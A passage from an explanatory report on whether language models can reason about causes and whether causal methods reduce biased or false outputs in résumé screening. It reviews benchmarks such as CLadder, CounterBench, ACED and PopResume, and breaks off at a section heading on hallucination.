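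The narrow set would also be a poor basis for screening job applicants. For income, it includes only age, sex, race and place of birth, and omits education and occupation. The wider set for unemployment includes marital status and recent childbirth. An employer that used only causal features would still have to decide which of them it may use.

### From tables to résumés

All the predictors in the 16 tasks learned from records of the true outcome. A general-purpose language model that scores résumés usually hasn't been trained on how an employer's past hires performed, so the success of the predictors that used all features is no evidence that the model's own correlations are accurate.

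Restricting the features is also harder with a résumé than with a table, where an analyst can delete a column. A résumé repeats the same information in many places, and models can infer race from an applicant's college even when the applicant's name is missing.

The risk from changing correlations does carry over, because it affects any screener that gives weight to a detail with no influence on the work. The method of testing carries over too. An employer could have the model score the résumés of past hires with and without such details, then compare both sets of scores with the hires' later performance in several offices or years. It would still have performance records only for people it had hired.

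Unlike a predictor fitted to a table, a language model can also be instructed to use only details that influence the work. To do so, it would have to distinguish causes from correlates and apply that distinction when it produces the score.

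## Whether language models can reason about causes

An employer who tells a screening model to use only details that influence the work relies on it to identify those details. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a program that learned from text can do this. That year Kıcıman and colleagues found that early models already gave strong answers to causal questions. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that such models recite causal statements from their training text. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, thought models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge or make high-stakes decisions precisely enough.

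Part of the disagreement comes from treating several abilities as one, when a model can be good at one and poor at another. Knowing a causal fact, for example that training improves the work, is largely a matter of memory. Calculating the effect of a change from a causal graph and some probabilities takes reasoning but little knowledge of the world. Discovering a causal relationship that nobody has written down usually takes experiments.

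### The causal-parrot argument

The argument starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, a mathematical result showing that observational data generally can't determine what an intervention would do without added causal assumptions. In the earlier club example, 62% of members and 38% of non-members perform well, even though the club has no effect. A club that improved people's work could produce the same figures, so no one could tell the two cases apart from such records, however many there were. If text is only more observational data, a model trained on it learns that club membership and good work go together, but more text won't teach it whether the club causes the good work.

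But text also includes reports of experiments. Suppose someone enrols a random half of the applicants in the club, finds that both halves do equally well, and publishes the result. A model can then learn from one sentence that the club has no effect. Zečević and colleagues make the same point with altitude and temperature. A scientist can infer from measurements that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, and anyone else can read this in an encyclopedia. They call this a "loop hole" in the theorem, because text can contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. The theorem therefore doesn't limit models to associations, and Zečević and colleagues don't use it to argue that models are limited in this way.

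They conjecture instead that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to predict that text. Proving this would require finding the relevant passages in the training data, which they consider nearly infeasible, so they could only test how well models answered.

One test used 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and two other models answered 50% and 20% correctly. GPT-3 answered all 20 correctly after seeing a few worked examples, and GPT-4 did so without any. These scores are hard to interpret, since always answering "yes" would have scored 75%, and GPT-4 may have seen an earlier version of the questions in training.

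A smaller test is more informative. Some of its 15 chains linked invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered every question correctly after seeing worked examples. It couldn't have done so by reciting facts about the world, because these things don't exist. It must have used a general rule about how causes link together, which it either learned from its training text or copied from the examples.

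The paper's own definition also weakens the claim in its title. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it got the answer. By that standard, a model trained on a lot of text is causal with respect to a great many questions. The stronger objection is that text contains false statements, and a model learns those too. For example, what people write about good employees includes many untested opinions.

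### Knowing causal facts

Newer models recall textbook causal facts very well. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Asia network, a standard teaching example whose eight variables include smoking, lung diseases and breathlessness. For each pair of variables, they asked a model how likely a direct causal link was, and separately how likely it was that there was none. If the two answers conflicted or were nearly equal, they recorded the model as uncertain. GPT-5.2's combined score was close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

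Weaker models depended on the information in the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 when given only the variables' names and 0.84 when also given detailed descriptions, which hinted at parts of the graph. Most of the models produced too many causal links. Several included a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness, bypassing the diseases in between. GPT-5.2's score may be partly due to the example being well known, since the graph is in many textbooks.

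Language models can infer too many causes or too few. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) reports research finding that GPT models inferred causes where there were none, while Alibaba's Qwen models often refused to infer a cause even when the text gave enough evidence. In hiring, a model that infers too many causes might conclude that attending a prestigious university makes people better at their jobs.

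### Calculating with a given graph

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to separate reasoning from memory. The program generates yes-or-no questions about association, interventions and counterfactuals. For each question, it picks a causal graph, a question type and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and calculates the correct answer.

In one question, a room goes dark if somebody has a brother and a candle has wax. The candle has wax, and the model must say whether the room would be dark if the person had no brother. The answer is no, because darkness requires both conditions. The rule is deliberately absurd, to stop a model from relying on everyday experience. Other questions state several probabilities and require arithmetic.

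Models have improved greatly on these questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new ones and tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on them. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, barely above chance, while models that reason in writing before they answer now often exceed 90%.

Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. These included length, the first, second and last probabilities given, and whether the question contained words such as "increase" or "instead of". The forest scored 87% without access to the causal graph.

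| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Direct effect | 81.2% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Indirect effect | 81.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

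The forest succeeds because the generator leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions about interventions give the probability of an outcome with and without some condition, then ask whether creating the condition would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers almost always gives the right answer. The same comparison would fail on the club example, because 0.62 is larger than 0.38 although joining the club changes nothing. CLadder evidently contains few questions in which confounding reverses or removes an effect.

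### What the missing information shows

Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a causal calculation needs. When they removed the background conditions, the causal graph or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In another test, deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0%, measured over 100 runs.

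They conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. Copies of the questions are widely available online, so the models could have been trained on them. Four smaller models that had probably not seen the questions scored between 52% and 64%, then exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples.

Comparing two numbers could also explain some of this evidence. If that usually gives the right answer, even a model that has never seen CLadder could do it, and removing the graph would barely lower its accuracy. The small drop shows that the questions hardly depend on the graph, but not whether the model would use a graph when the answer did depend on it. General knowledge may also help a model guess the direction of an effect when the probabilities are missing, at least in stories that match everyday experience.

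Two rows of the table also fit poorly with the idea that models have simply absorbed the patterns. In questions about collider bias, two things influence a common effect but not each other, so the correct answer is always that neither affects the other, and the wording alone determines whether that means "yes" or "no". This is the easiest pattern in the data, and the forest finds it every time, yet GPT-5.6 Sol gets three in ten of these questions wrong. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the forest does no better than chance, while the reasoning models get about 94%. The models might have learned a subtler pattern there, but nobody has shown one. The counterfactual results are the study's best evidence that reasoning models can work through a causal structure they are given.

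The errors about colliders matter for hiring because an employer's performance records cover only the people it selected. A model could draw false conclusions from the correlations that this selection creates.

### One-word answers

Clarke and colleagues checked their conclusion on a similar set of questions, *CounterBench*. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote its 1,200 yes-or-no questions with invented names so that general knowledge would be useless. In one of them, Nuv causes Druk, and Plog happens when Druk does not. Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The model must decide whether Wrox would still happen without Nuv. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog happens, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox.

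The OpenAI models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, about what guessing would give. A random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench has superficial patterns that the models weren't using.

However, the prompt asked for a one-word answer, and earlier results for GPT-4o suggest that this matters a lot. When Chen, Singh and colleagues tested the model, it scored 52.8% when asked to answer directly, almost the same as the 52.2% in the later study, and 75.8% when told to work step by step. It scored 89.4% with their own procedure, which makes the model list the known facts, apply the imagined change, follow the consequences and check the result. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions and took four hours. GPT-4o's near-chance score on one-word answers is therefore poor evidence of what it can do when allowed to write a longer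 answer.

The one-word format explains less about the newest models' scores. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could reason before answering and still scored only 50.3% and 52.1%, though they answered about 94% of CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals correctly. They may have reasoned very little because the prompt made the task look simple. Or they may have given nearly the same answer every time, which scores about 50% because half of the correct answers are "yes". GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types when Chen, Singh and colleagues asked it to answer directly. A test that let the newest models write out their steps would help to explain their low scores.

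The result from one-word answers may be more informative about screening than about causal reasoning. A screener that gives its score before its reason uses much the same format, and a model that can trace causes when it writes out its reasoning may not do so in that format.

### Open-ended questions

Real what-if questions rarely come with a complete list of rules. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the explanations. It broke each answer into claims and checked whether the text supported each causal step. It also graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the imagined premise and covering the important mechanisms.

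GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in every model's weak answers was a causal gap, where the answer states a consequence without explaining how it would happen. The models did worse on history and society than on science and technology. On average, GPT-5.4 accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's causal steps in science and technology, but only 57% in history and society, which are closer to hiring.

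These scores measure whether an explanation is coherent. A model could score well by coherently explaining why club members make better employees, even though the club does nothing to improve their work. The judge also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, although its scores agreed fairly closely with those of human judges.

### Finding causes by experiment

In all these tests, the prompt either supplies the facts or leaves the model to imagine them. Deciding what to investigate is harder. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) gave models a budget for observing and experimenting on simulated systems whose variables had meaningless names. The models had to find which variables directly influence an outcome.

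To find a variable's direct effect, an investigator changes that variable and holds the others fixed. Otherwise an indirect effect can look like a direct one. For example, moving an employee closer to the office might improve their work only because they arrive on time. An experiment that changed the address and let arrival times vary would show an effect, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the address affects the work directly.

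When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 properly controlled results, it identified the right variables in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when they gave it the same amount of uncontrolled data. In a separate test, they showed it the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect, and it did not run a controlled experiment in any of 15 attempts. Across 13 models, they traced 94.5% of errors to drawing conclusions before collecting enough evidence. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that stopping too early is a major weakness.

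Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, compared how well models answer a causal question with how well they work out which question to ask. In one part of the benchmark, the researchers give the model a question, such as whether one variable affects another, and it may collect data before answering. Nine of 17 models answered 96% or more of these questions correctly in at least one set-up. When a program split the work into planning, analysis and interpretation, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% correctly, GPT-6.1 Sol 66% and GPT-6 Astra 62%.

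The other part is a repair task. The output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls. Their names are realistic, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so background knowledge doesn't help. The score for a fix is

benefit = (output with the fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

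If output is 60 and the best fix would raise it to 100, a fix that raises it to 95 has a benefit of 35/40, or 0.875, just short of the 0.9 needed to pass. The model must also explain the cause correctly for a repair to be accepted.

GPT-6 Astra's repairs were accepted in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the posed questions correctly in the split set-up, but fewer than 4% of its repairs were accepted. The next table leaves out the explanation and gives the share of systems each model fixed for five of the nine kinds of fault.

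| What makes the fault hard to repair | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is hidden, and only one control reaches it | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

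For the two GPT-6 models, each percentage comes from only 18 attempts, so 6% is a single success. But all 12 models that attempted repairs did poorly when a problem had two independent causes, and agents rarely recommended a fix for both. An employer could easily face such a problem, for example if new hires were struggling because a course had got worse and a new manager gave poor instructions. Fixing only one cause would help a little, which might persuade an investigator to stop there.

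GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually started well, testing a control that mattered and moving it in the helpful direction in about 90% of cases. But they tried a fix that worked in only about half of their investigations, mostly because they missed a second control or the right dose. Poor record-keeping was part of the problem for some models, which saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

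A simple script found fixes nearly as often as the best model. It measured which controls correlated with output, tested the most promising ones, and fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the script's success came from testing correlations systematically, without any understanding of the system. It explained the causes poorly and failed when there were two causes.

### Which abilities a screening decision needs

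An employer can score an applicant without running an experiment, but somebody has to establish beforehand what influences performance in the job. A model's memory is a weak basis for that, even if it recalls textbooks well, but the model can suggest what to investigate. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which its system helps people clarify assumptions and choose methods, established algorithms look for the causes, and users approve the important decisions. An employer who works this way can name the person who accepted each assumption, and an applicant can dispute the assumption.

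Answering a rejected applicant who asks what would have changed the result takes calculation. Once the employer has settled on a causal model, ordinary software can do this. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) write causal models as computer code that can be run to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. The language model then only has to translate the applicant's question correctly, and that translation is easier to check than a long chain of reasoning.

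An agent could audit the screener by choosing which details of a résumé to change and comparing the scores, but this takes experimental skill. The results on repair tasks suggest that the agent might find one detail that lowers an applicant's score and miss a second. It would be safer to start with a script that tests every detail on a fixed list, and then the most likely combinations. The agent could propose additions to the list.

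An accountable decision also requires the model to apply its causal knowledge, which none of these benchmarks tests. The employer can ask the model whether club membership makes anyone better at the job, and compare the answer with the result of a paired test of the club's effect on scores. If the model answers "no" but membership still raises the scores, its causal knowledge isn't controlling its decisions. The test should use the same prompt and answer format as the real screening, because a model that reasons well at length may do much worse when it has to give a score immediately.

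## Whether causal methods reduce biased outputs

When a model's causal knowledge doesn't control its scores, some researchers trace the resulting gap in scores between groups to the parts of a résumé that produce it. This shows an employer what to fix but doesn't change the screener. Others try to remove the gap by rewording the prompt or by taking part of the task away from the model.

### Measuring bias by path

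How much a detail such as club membership widens the gap between two groups depends partly on the membership rate in each group. Paired tests can't reveal these rates. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) take such rates from US population data. They built 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

Each résumé starts from a real person's record in a census survey, which gives gender, race, age, state and education. A model fitted to a second survey adds a plausible number of years of experience. Men and women in this dataset therefore differ in education and experience roughly as they do among people who hold these jobs. The first name comes from official statistics for that gender and age, and the surname comes from census counts for that race. Fixed rules then turn the profile into a résumé that doesn't state gender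 or race, and a screener scores it from 0 to 100.

Yu and colleagues split the effect of gender into a path through qualifications (education and experience), a path through name and address, and a direct effect, which is whatever remains. In simplified notation, let Y(a, b, c) be the average score if the screener treats applicants as gender a, while their qualifications are what they would have been for gender b and their names and addresses what they would have been for gender c. With m for men and f for women,

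direct = Y(m, f, f) − Y(f, f, f)

qualifications = ½ [Y(m, m, m) − Y(m, f, m)] + ½ [Y(m, m, f) − Y(m, f, f)]

name and address = ½ [Y(m, m, m) − Y(m, m, f)] + ½ [Y(m, f, m) − Y(m, f, f)]

The three effects add up to the total, Y(m, m, m) − Y(f, f, f). Qualifications and address can influence each other, so the result depends on which changes first, and the formulas average over both orders.

For each of the five jobs, the researchers tested text résumés, images of résumés, and images that included a synthetic photograph. They used four models for each format and analysed gender and race separately, which made 120 cases. The table gives some of the results for gender in points, where a positive number means that the result favoured men.

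| Screener and job | Qualifications | Name and address | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, schoolteachers | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | 1.63 | −0.78 | −0.88 | −0.03 |
| InternVL2 8B, construction labourers, no photograph | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| InternVL2 8B, construction labourers, with photograph | 0.19 | −0.39 | 7.36 | 7.16 |

For schoolteachers, the gap comes almost entirely from qualifications, which an employer might be able to defend as a business necessity. For software developers, an auditor who compared average scores would find no gap, because qualifications favour men by 1.6 points and the other two effects together favour women by about as much. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out in this way in 6 of the 120 cases. In 53 cases, qualifications and the path through name and address both had significant effects.

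Photographs noticeably enlarged the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. InternVL2 had by far the largest increase in the gender results, and most of the other effects were no more than a point or two out of 100. A gap that small can still determine who gets an interview if many applicants score close to the cut-off.

### What the direct effect means

In 49 of the 80 cases without photographs, the estimated direct effect was significantly different from zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred gender or race from details such as the name or education and used it in scoring. Models may well do this, but the researchers' causal graph assigns that influence to the path through the name or the path through qualifications. Under their rules, gender affects the text of a résumé only through the name, state, education and experience. If all of these stay the same, the screener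 receives the same text, so the true direct effect must be zero.

The measured effects probably reflect how the researchers simplified the data. They sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral groups, states into four regions, and education into three levels. If a screener's decisions depend on differences within one of these categories, the calculation can count that influence as a direct effect.

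Another problem is Y(m, f, f), the average score of men with women's names and qualifications, because few men have female-typical names. It enters the direct effect with a plus sign and the other two effects with a minus sign, so any error in it pushes the direct effect in the opposite direction from the others. In 13 of the 20 text-only cases for gender, the direct effect and the effect of name and address do have opposite signs. When Mistral 7B scored construction labourers, these two effects were −2.43 and +2.43.

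The estimate for qualifications is safer because it compares quantities that involve the same names, which should cancel much of the error. A paired test is a simpler way to measure the effect of names and requires no causal graph.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true size of the biases they estimate. They suggest building a screener with a known bias and checking whether the method recovers it, but leave this to future work. Their survey records also describe people who already have the job. If employers had demanded more of women than of men, the women in the data would be better qualified than typical female applicants, and the path through qualifications would look too favourable to women. Most of the models are small, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current screeners.

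### From a name to a job

In *BiasCause*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the same kind of inference in models' own accounts of their reasoning. They wrote 1,788 questions and asked four models from 2024 to draw the causal graph behind each answer. In 588 of the questions, the model had to recommend a job or a field of study, or guess a personality trait, from only a name, such as Edward. The right answer to these questions is that a name doesn't provide enough information.

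All four models were right less than 14.7% of the time. In 46% to 63% of the wrong answers, the model's graph inferred a group from the name and then used the group to explain the outcome. Such a graph might run from name to gender to interest in science. In the rest, the graph went straight from the name to the outcome or contained some other false link.

Xie and colleagues say that models confuse correlation with causation when their causal graphs have an arrow from name to gender, since being called Edward doesn't cause someone to be male. But the arrow may only reflect the order in which the model drew its conclusions, and inferring gender from a name is usually correct. Inferring a suitable job from gender is the more serious fault. The researchers also accept that the graphs may not match what happened inside the model.

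Another 800 questions asked which group is more likely to have some characteristic, such as being the main carers for elderly parents. The best model got 13.8% right, but the benchmark marks any answer that names a group without adequate qualification as wrong, even where statistics support it. The score therefore depends on a list, made in advance, of outcomes that a protected attribute should not explain. On 400 questions where a group was the right answer, such as who mainly worked in early textile mills, all four models scored above 90%. The models were therefore willing to name groups, and in the names test they did so even without good evidence.

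### Prompts based on a causal graph

An employer who uses a model through a vendor's website can change little except the prompt. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) derive prompts from a causal graph of how a model reaches an answer. In the graph, the decision depends directly on facts that don't mention anyone's group and on text that does. Those facts depend on the situation and the people involved, such as a driver and a teacher.

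In this graph, being male and being a chief executive go together in training text because writers have mentioned male executives more often than female ones, not because being male causes anyone to be a chief executive. Li and colleagues treat this as selection, as if someone had chosen the text from a larger and more balanced collection. A prompt can then act as a second selection that counteracts the first.

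They propose three strategies. The first directs the model to facts that don't involve the group, the second tells it to assume that men and women are equally common in each occupation, and the third tells it not to use gender at all. They also present a theorem that if the strategies fully succeed, the decision will be independent of the group, because neither direct influence on the decision will depend on the group.

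The proof treats the two influences separately, which isn't enough. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict whether two coins match, even though knowing both gives the answer. Similarly, two pieces of information can each be unrelated to a person's gender and still reveal it in combination. The theorem therefore needs the stronger assumption that the two influences *together* are independent of the group. Nobody can observe directly whether a prompt has achieved this, so the method has to be judged by its results.

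The main test uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one, a driver offers a teacher a ride, but "she" has an accident on the way. A model that associates teachers with women may answer that the teacher had the accident. The researchers first replace the pronoun with each occupation in turn and ask the model which sentence is more likely. They then put its answer before the original question, along with a statement that both occupations are equally likely to be male or female. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent.

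| Model | Pronoun fits the stereotype | Pronoun goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 79.2 → 74.0 | 43.0 → 73.3 | 36.2 → 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0 → 84.7 | 63.0 → 72.7 | 31.1 → 11.9 |
| Claude 2 | 92.1 → 75.2 | 67.6 → 74.1 | 24.6 → 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 82.5 → 94.6 | 15.5 → 2.2 |

GPT-4 improved on the harder sentences and did almost as well as before on the others. With Claude 2, most of the gap closed because the model did worse on the sentences that fit the stereotype. Its average accuracy fell by about five percentage points, which measuring only the gap would not show.

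Most of the improvement came from asking the gender-free question first, which made the model commit to an answer before gender could influence it. Without either part of the prompt, on sentences that go against the stereotype, GPT-4 chose the right person in the gender-free version but the wrong one in the original question 27% of the time. The statement about equal numbers of men and women reduced this only to 26%. Asking the gender-free question first reduced it to 5%, and doing both reduced it to 2%.

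An employer could copy this by removing names and pronouns, asking which candidate better meets the requirements, and using that answer. But the method is harder to apply to résumés, because the facts in them can reveal a candidate's group. In the earlier example, club membership produces the whole gap even though it doesn't state anyone's gender or race. Li and colleagues acknowledge that facts may depend on the group even when they don't mention it explicitly. Karvonen and Marks also found that instructions not to use race or gender became unreliable when they added ordinary details about a company to the prompt.

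An employer might not want these methods to succeed completely, because a decision that is independent of the group gives both groups the same selection rate, even when one has had more training. Li and colleagues accept that some uses of group information are legitimate, such as considering sex in medical treatment. The user has to decide which uses are legitimate before writing the prompt.

### Choosing the facts before the model writes

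*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes a five-step procedure in which software other than the language model handles most of the causal reasoning. In the paper's example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment-support service and asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. Sex should have no direct effect on employment or salary, but differences that come through education are acceptable.

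1. A language model identifies the variables in the request. Sex and age are given, and education, employment and salary are missing.
2. Statistical software uses census data to estimate how the missing variables depend on the given ones.
3. The procedure takes a causal graph from a library, or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove and which paths to allow, and the software adjusts the population data accordingly.
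5. The software draws a set of values from the adjusted data and puts them in the prompt. The model writes a story around them, and a check confirms that they appear in it correctly. If they don't, the procedure asks the model again.

The adjustment in the fourth step preserves people's ranks. Suppose a woman earns more than 60% of women with the same age, education and employment. To remove the direct effect of sex on salary, the software gives her the salary that exceeds 60% of salaries among comparable men. The software works through the graph in causal order, so any change to education carries through to employment and salary.

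If the analyst removes every effect of sex, the fictional women have the same distribution of education, employment and salary as men of the same age. This requires choosing a reference group, which in these experiments was men for sex and White people for race. Using women as the reference would also produce equality, but at women's current levels of education and pay.

The procedure can also work backwards. Suppose the request describes a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000, and asks for the person's sex. Once the software has removed all the effects, it ignores the degree, job and salary and chooses the sex according to the shares of men and women among 40-year-olds.

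Okanović and colleagues tested four models, from Qwen3-4B to Gemma 4-31B, on three US surveys and one artificial population whose causal graph they knew. They used one of the four, Qwen3.8-27B, to read all the stories and extract the facts needed to measure the gaps between groups. When they removed every effect, the 95% confidence interval for the total gap included zero in all 20 comparisons (five outcomes for each of the four models).

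This is a good result, although an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the gap is exactly zero, and each result comes from one run. Of the results, it also depends least on causal reasoning, because software could achieve equal rates without a graph by assigning each fictional person's sex at random. An analyst needs the graph to remove some effects and keep others. The researchers tested this on the artificial population by allowing sex to affect salary through education. As intended, a larger gap remained than after full removal.

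The four models gave similar results because the software had already chosen each person's education, job and salary before the model began to write. One comparison method instead put the relevant probabilities from the same population data in the prompt and let the model choose these facts. The resulting stories reproduced the population's causal effects less accurately than those written from values the software had drawn.

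The check covers only the facts that the researchers extract. Two stories could give a man and a woman the same job and salary but describe him as ambitious and her as helpful. Okanović and colleagues warn that removing the measured effects doesn't guarantee a story free of stereotypes.

An employer also cannot use the procedure unchanged to score résumés. If a request includes real facts that the protected attribute may have influenced, such as an applicant's education, the researchers propose replacing them with their adjusted values. That is reasonable for a fictional person, but for a real applicant it would mean scoring a résumé the applicant did not submit. An employer could instead borrow the procedure's division of work, with the language model extracting the qualifications from each résumé and a simple program calculating the score from those the employer has approved. The model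 could still misread a résumé, but an applicant could check the extracted facts and dispute them.

### Choosing the permitted paths

Suppose women in some population earn $9,000 a year less than men of the same age. Of this gap, $4,000 is a direct effect of sex, $3,000 comes through education (including its influence on employment), and $2,000 comes through employment independently of education. If these effects are additive, the same data and graph allow several answers.

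| What the analyst allows to affect salary | Gap that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing that sex has influenced | $0 |
| Education | $3,000 |
| Education and employment | $5,000 |

Each row is the correct result of a different moral choice, and more data wouldn't settle which choice to make. An analyst who thinks schools held women back might choose the first row, while one who thinks women had a fair chance at education might choose the second.

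The choices also constrain each other. Okanović and colleagues can guarantee that the data determine the permitted effects if the analyst allows, along with each variable, any of its direct causes that sex has influenced. An analyst who allows employment would then also have to allow education. Allowing employment without education requires the untestable assumption that people would keep their ranks if their circumstances changed. The method also keeps or removes all associations between sex and background variables such as age, race and region together, so an analyst can't accept a difference due to age and reject one due to region.

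Yu and colleagues decide in advance that education and experience are job-related and that name and address are proxies, though they say other groupings are possible. A degree is plainly relevant for a nurse but much less so for a construction labourer, and an address may matter if the job requires someone to be on site at short notice. Counting education as a proxy wouldn't change any screener's scores, but it would turn a gap that the employer might defend into evidence of discrimination.

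An employer should record the permitted paths before seeing how much of the gap each one explains, because otherwise it could see the results and then declare the largest path job-related. A written list also gives a rejected applicant something specific to dispute, such as the claim that a degree helps people do the job.

### Stereotypes formed on the job

A permitted-path list relies on the screener's habits staying the same after the audit, but models that see the results of their own decisions can acquire new habits. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the player learns immediately whether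 the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know this.

The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how strongly a player sorts the groups into different types, the researchers calculate

stratification = 2 − average over groups of [−Σ p × log₂ p]

where p is the share of a group's hires that went to each type of job. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, and 2 if each group gets only one type. If every group had 85% of its hires in one type and 15% in another, the index would be 1.39.

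| Player | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models sorted people more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. The evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse is weaker. Of the two models built to reason at length, o3 had the highest score but DeepSeek-R1 was close to the average, and asking ordinary models to reason before answering usually reduced the sorting slightly. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

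The invented names probably weren't the cause, since the groups generally ended up in different jobs from one run to the next. A model might hire a Tufa as a doctor and, after that hire succeeded, keep choosing Tufa for similar jobs. It would have no good evidence for doing so, because 40 hires spread over 16 combinations of group and job type average 2.5 per combination, far too few to detect a difference.

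However, sorting people this way did not reduce the expected number of good hires. Any pattern of hiring averages 36 successes out of 40, and the models were told only to make as many good hires as possible. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, which gave the models more reason to try other groups, most models sorted people less.

Telling the models to be fair, or saying that the city valued diversity, had limited effects. Paying them for variety worked much better. The bonus was

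1 / (1 + number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job)

so the first such hire earned a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini sorted people less than random choice would. But a real employer who copied it would be using each applicant's group in the decision, which disparate-treatment law forbids. Wu and colleagues also point out that it could reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differed in education.

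The researchers also gave the models more information in a similar game about finding cities for refugees. Adding each person's age and education reduced sorting by ethnic group by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42. The models may have started sorting people by education instead, so this doesn't show that they had stopped drawing conclusions from too little evidence.

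A test before the first hire would miss this kind of bias because the bias doesn't exist yet. An average over many runs could also miss it, since a group that does badly in one run may do well in another, but an employer's applicants go through only one. An employer whose screener keeps a record of how past hires turned out should therefore repeat the paired tests regularly, with the screener's current memory in the prompt. The employer could also leave names and other proxies out of that memory, so that a few lucky or unlucky hires are less likely to count for or against everyone in the same group.

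## Whether causal methods reduce false outputs

A screener that treats every group alike can still reject someone because of something untrue. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or contradicts the material the model was given. In screening, a model might credit a rival candidate with a licence that no résumé mentions, or misread an applicant's five years of experience as two. It might also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, for example that a year out of work shows a lack of commitment. Anyone with the résumés can catch an invented licence or a misreading, but disputing a bad inference takes evidence about what affects job performance.

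### Asserting what goes together

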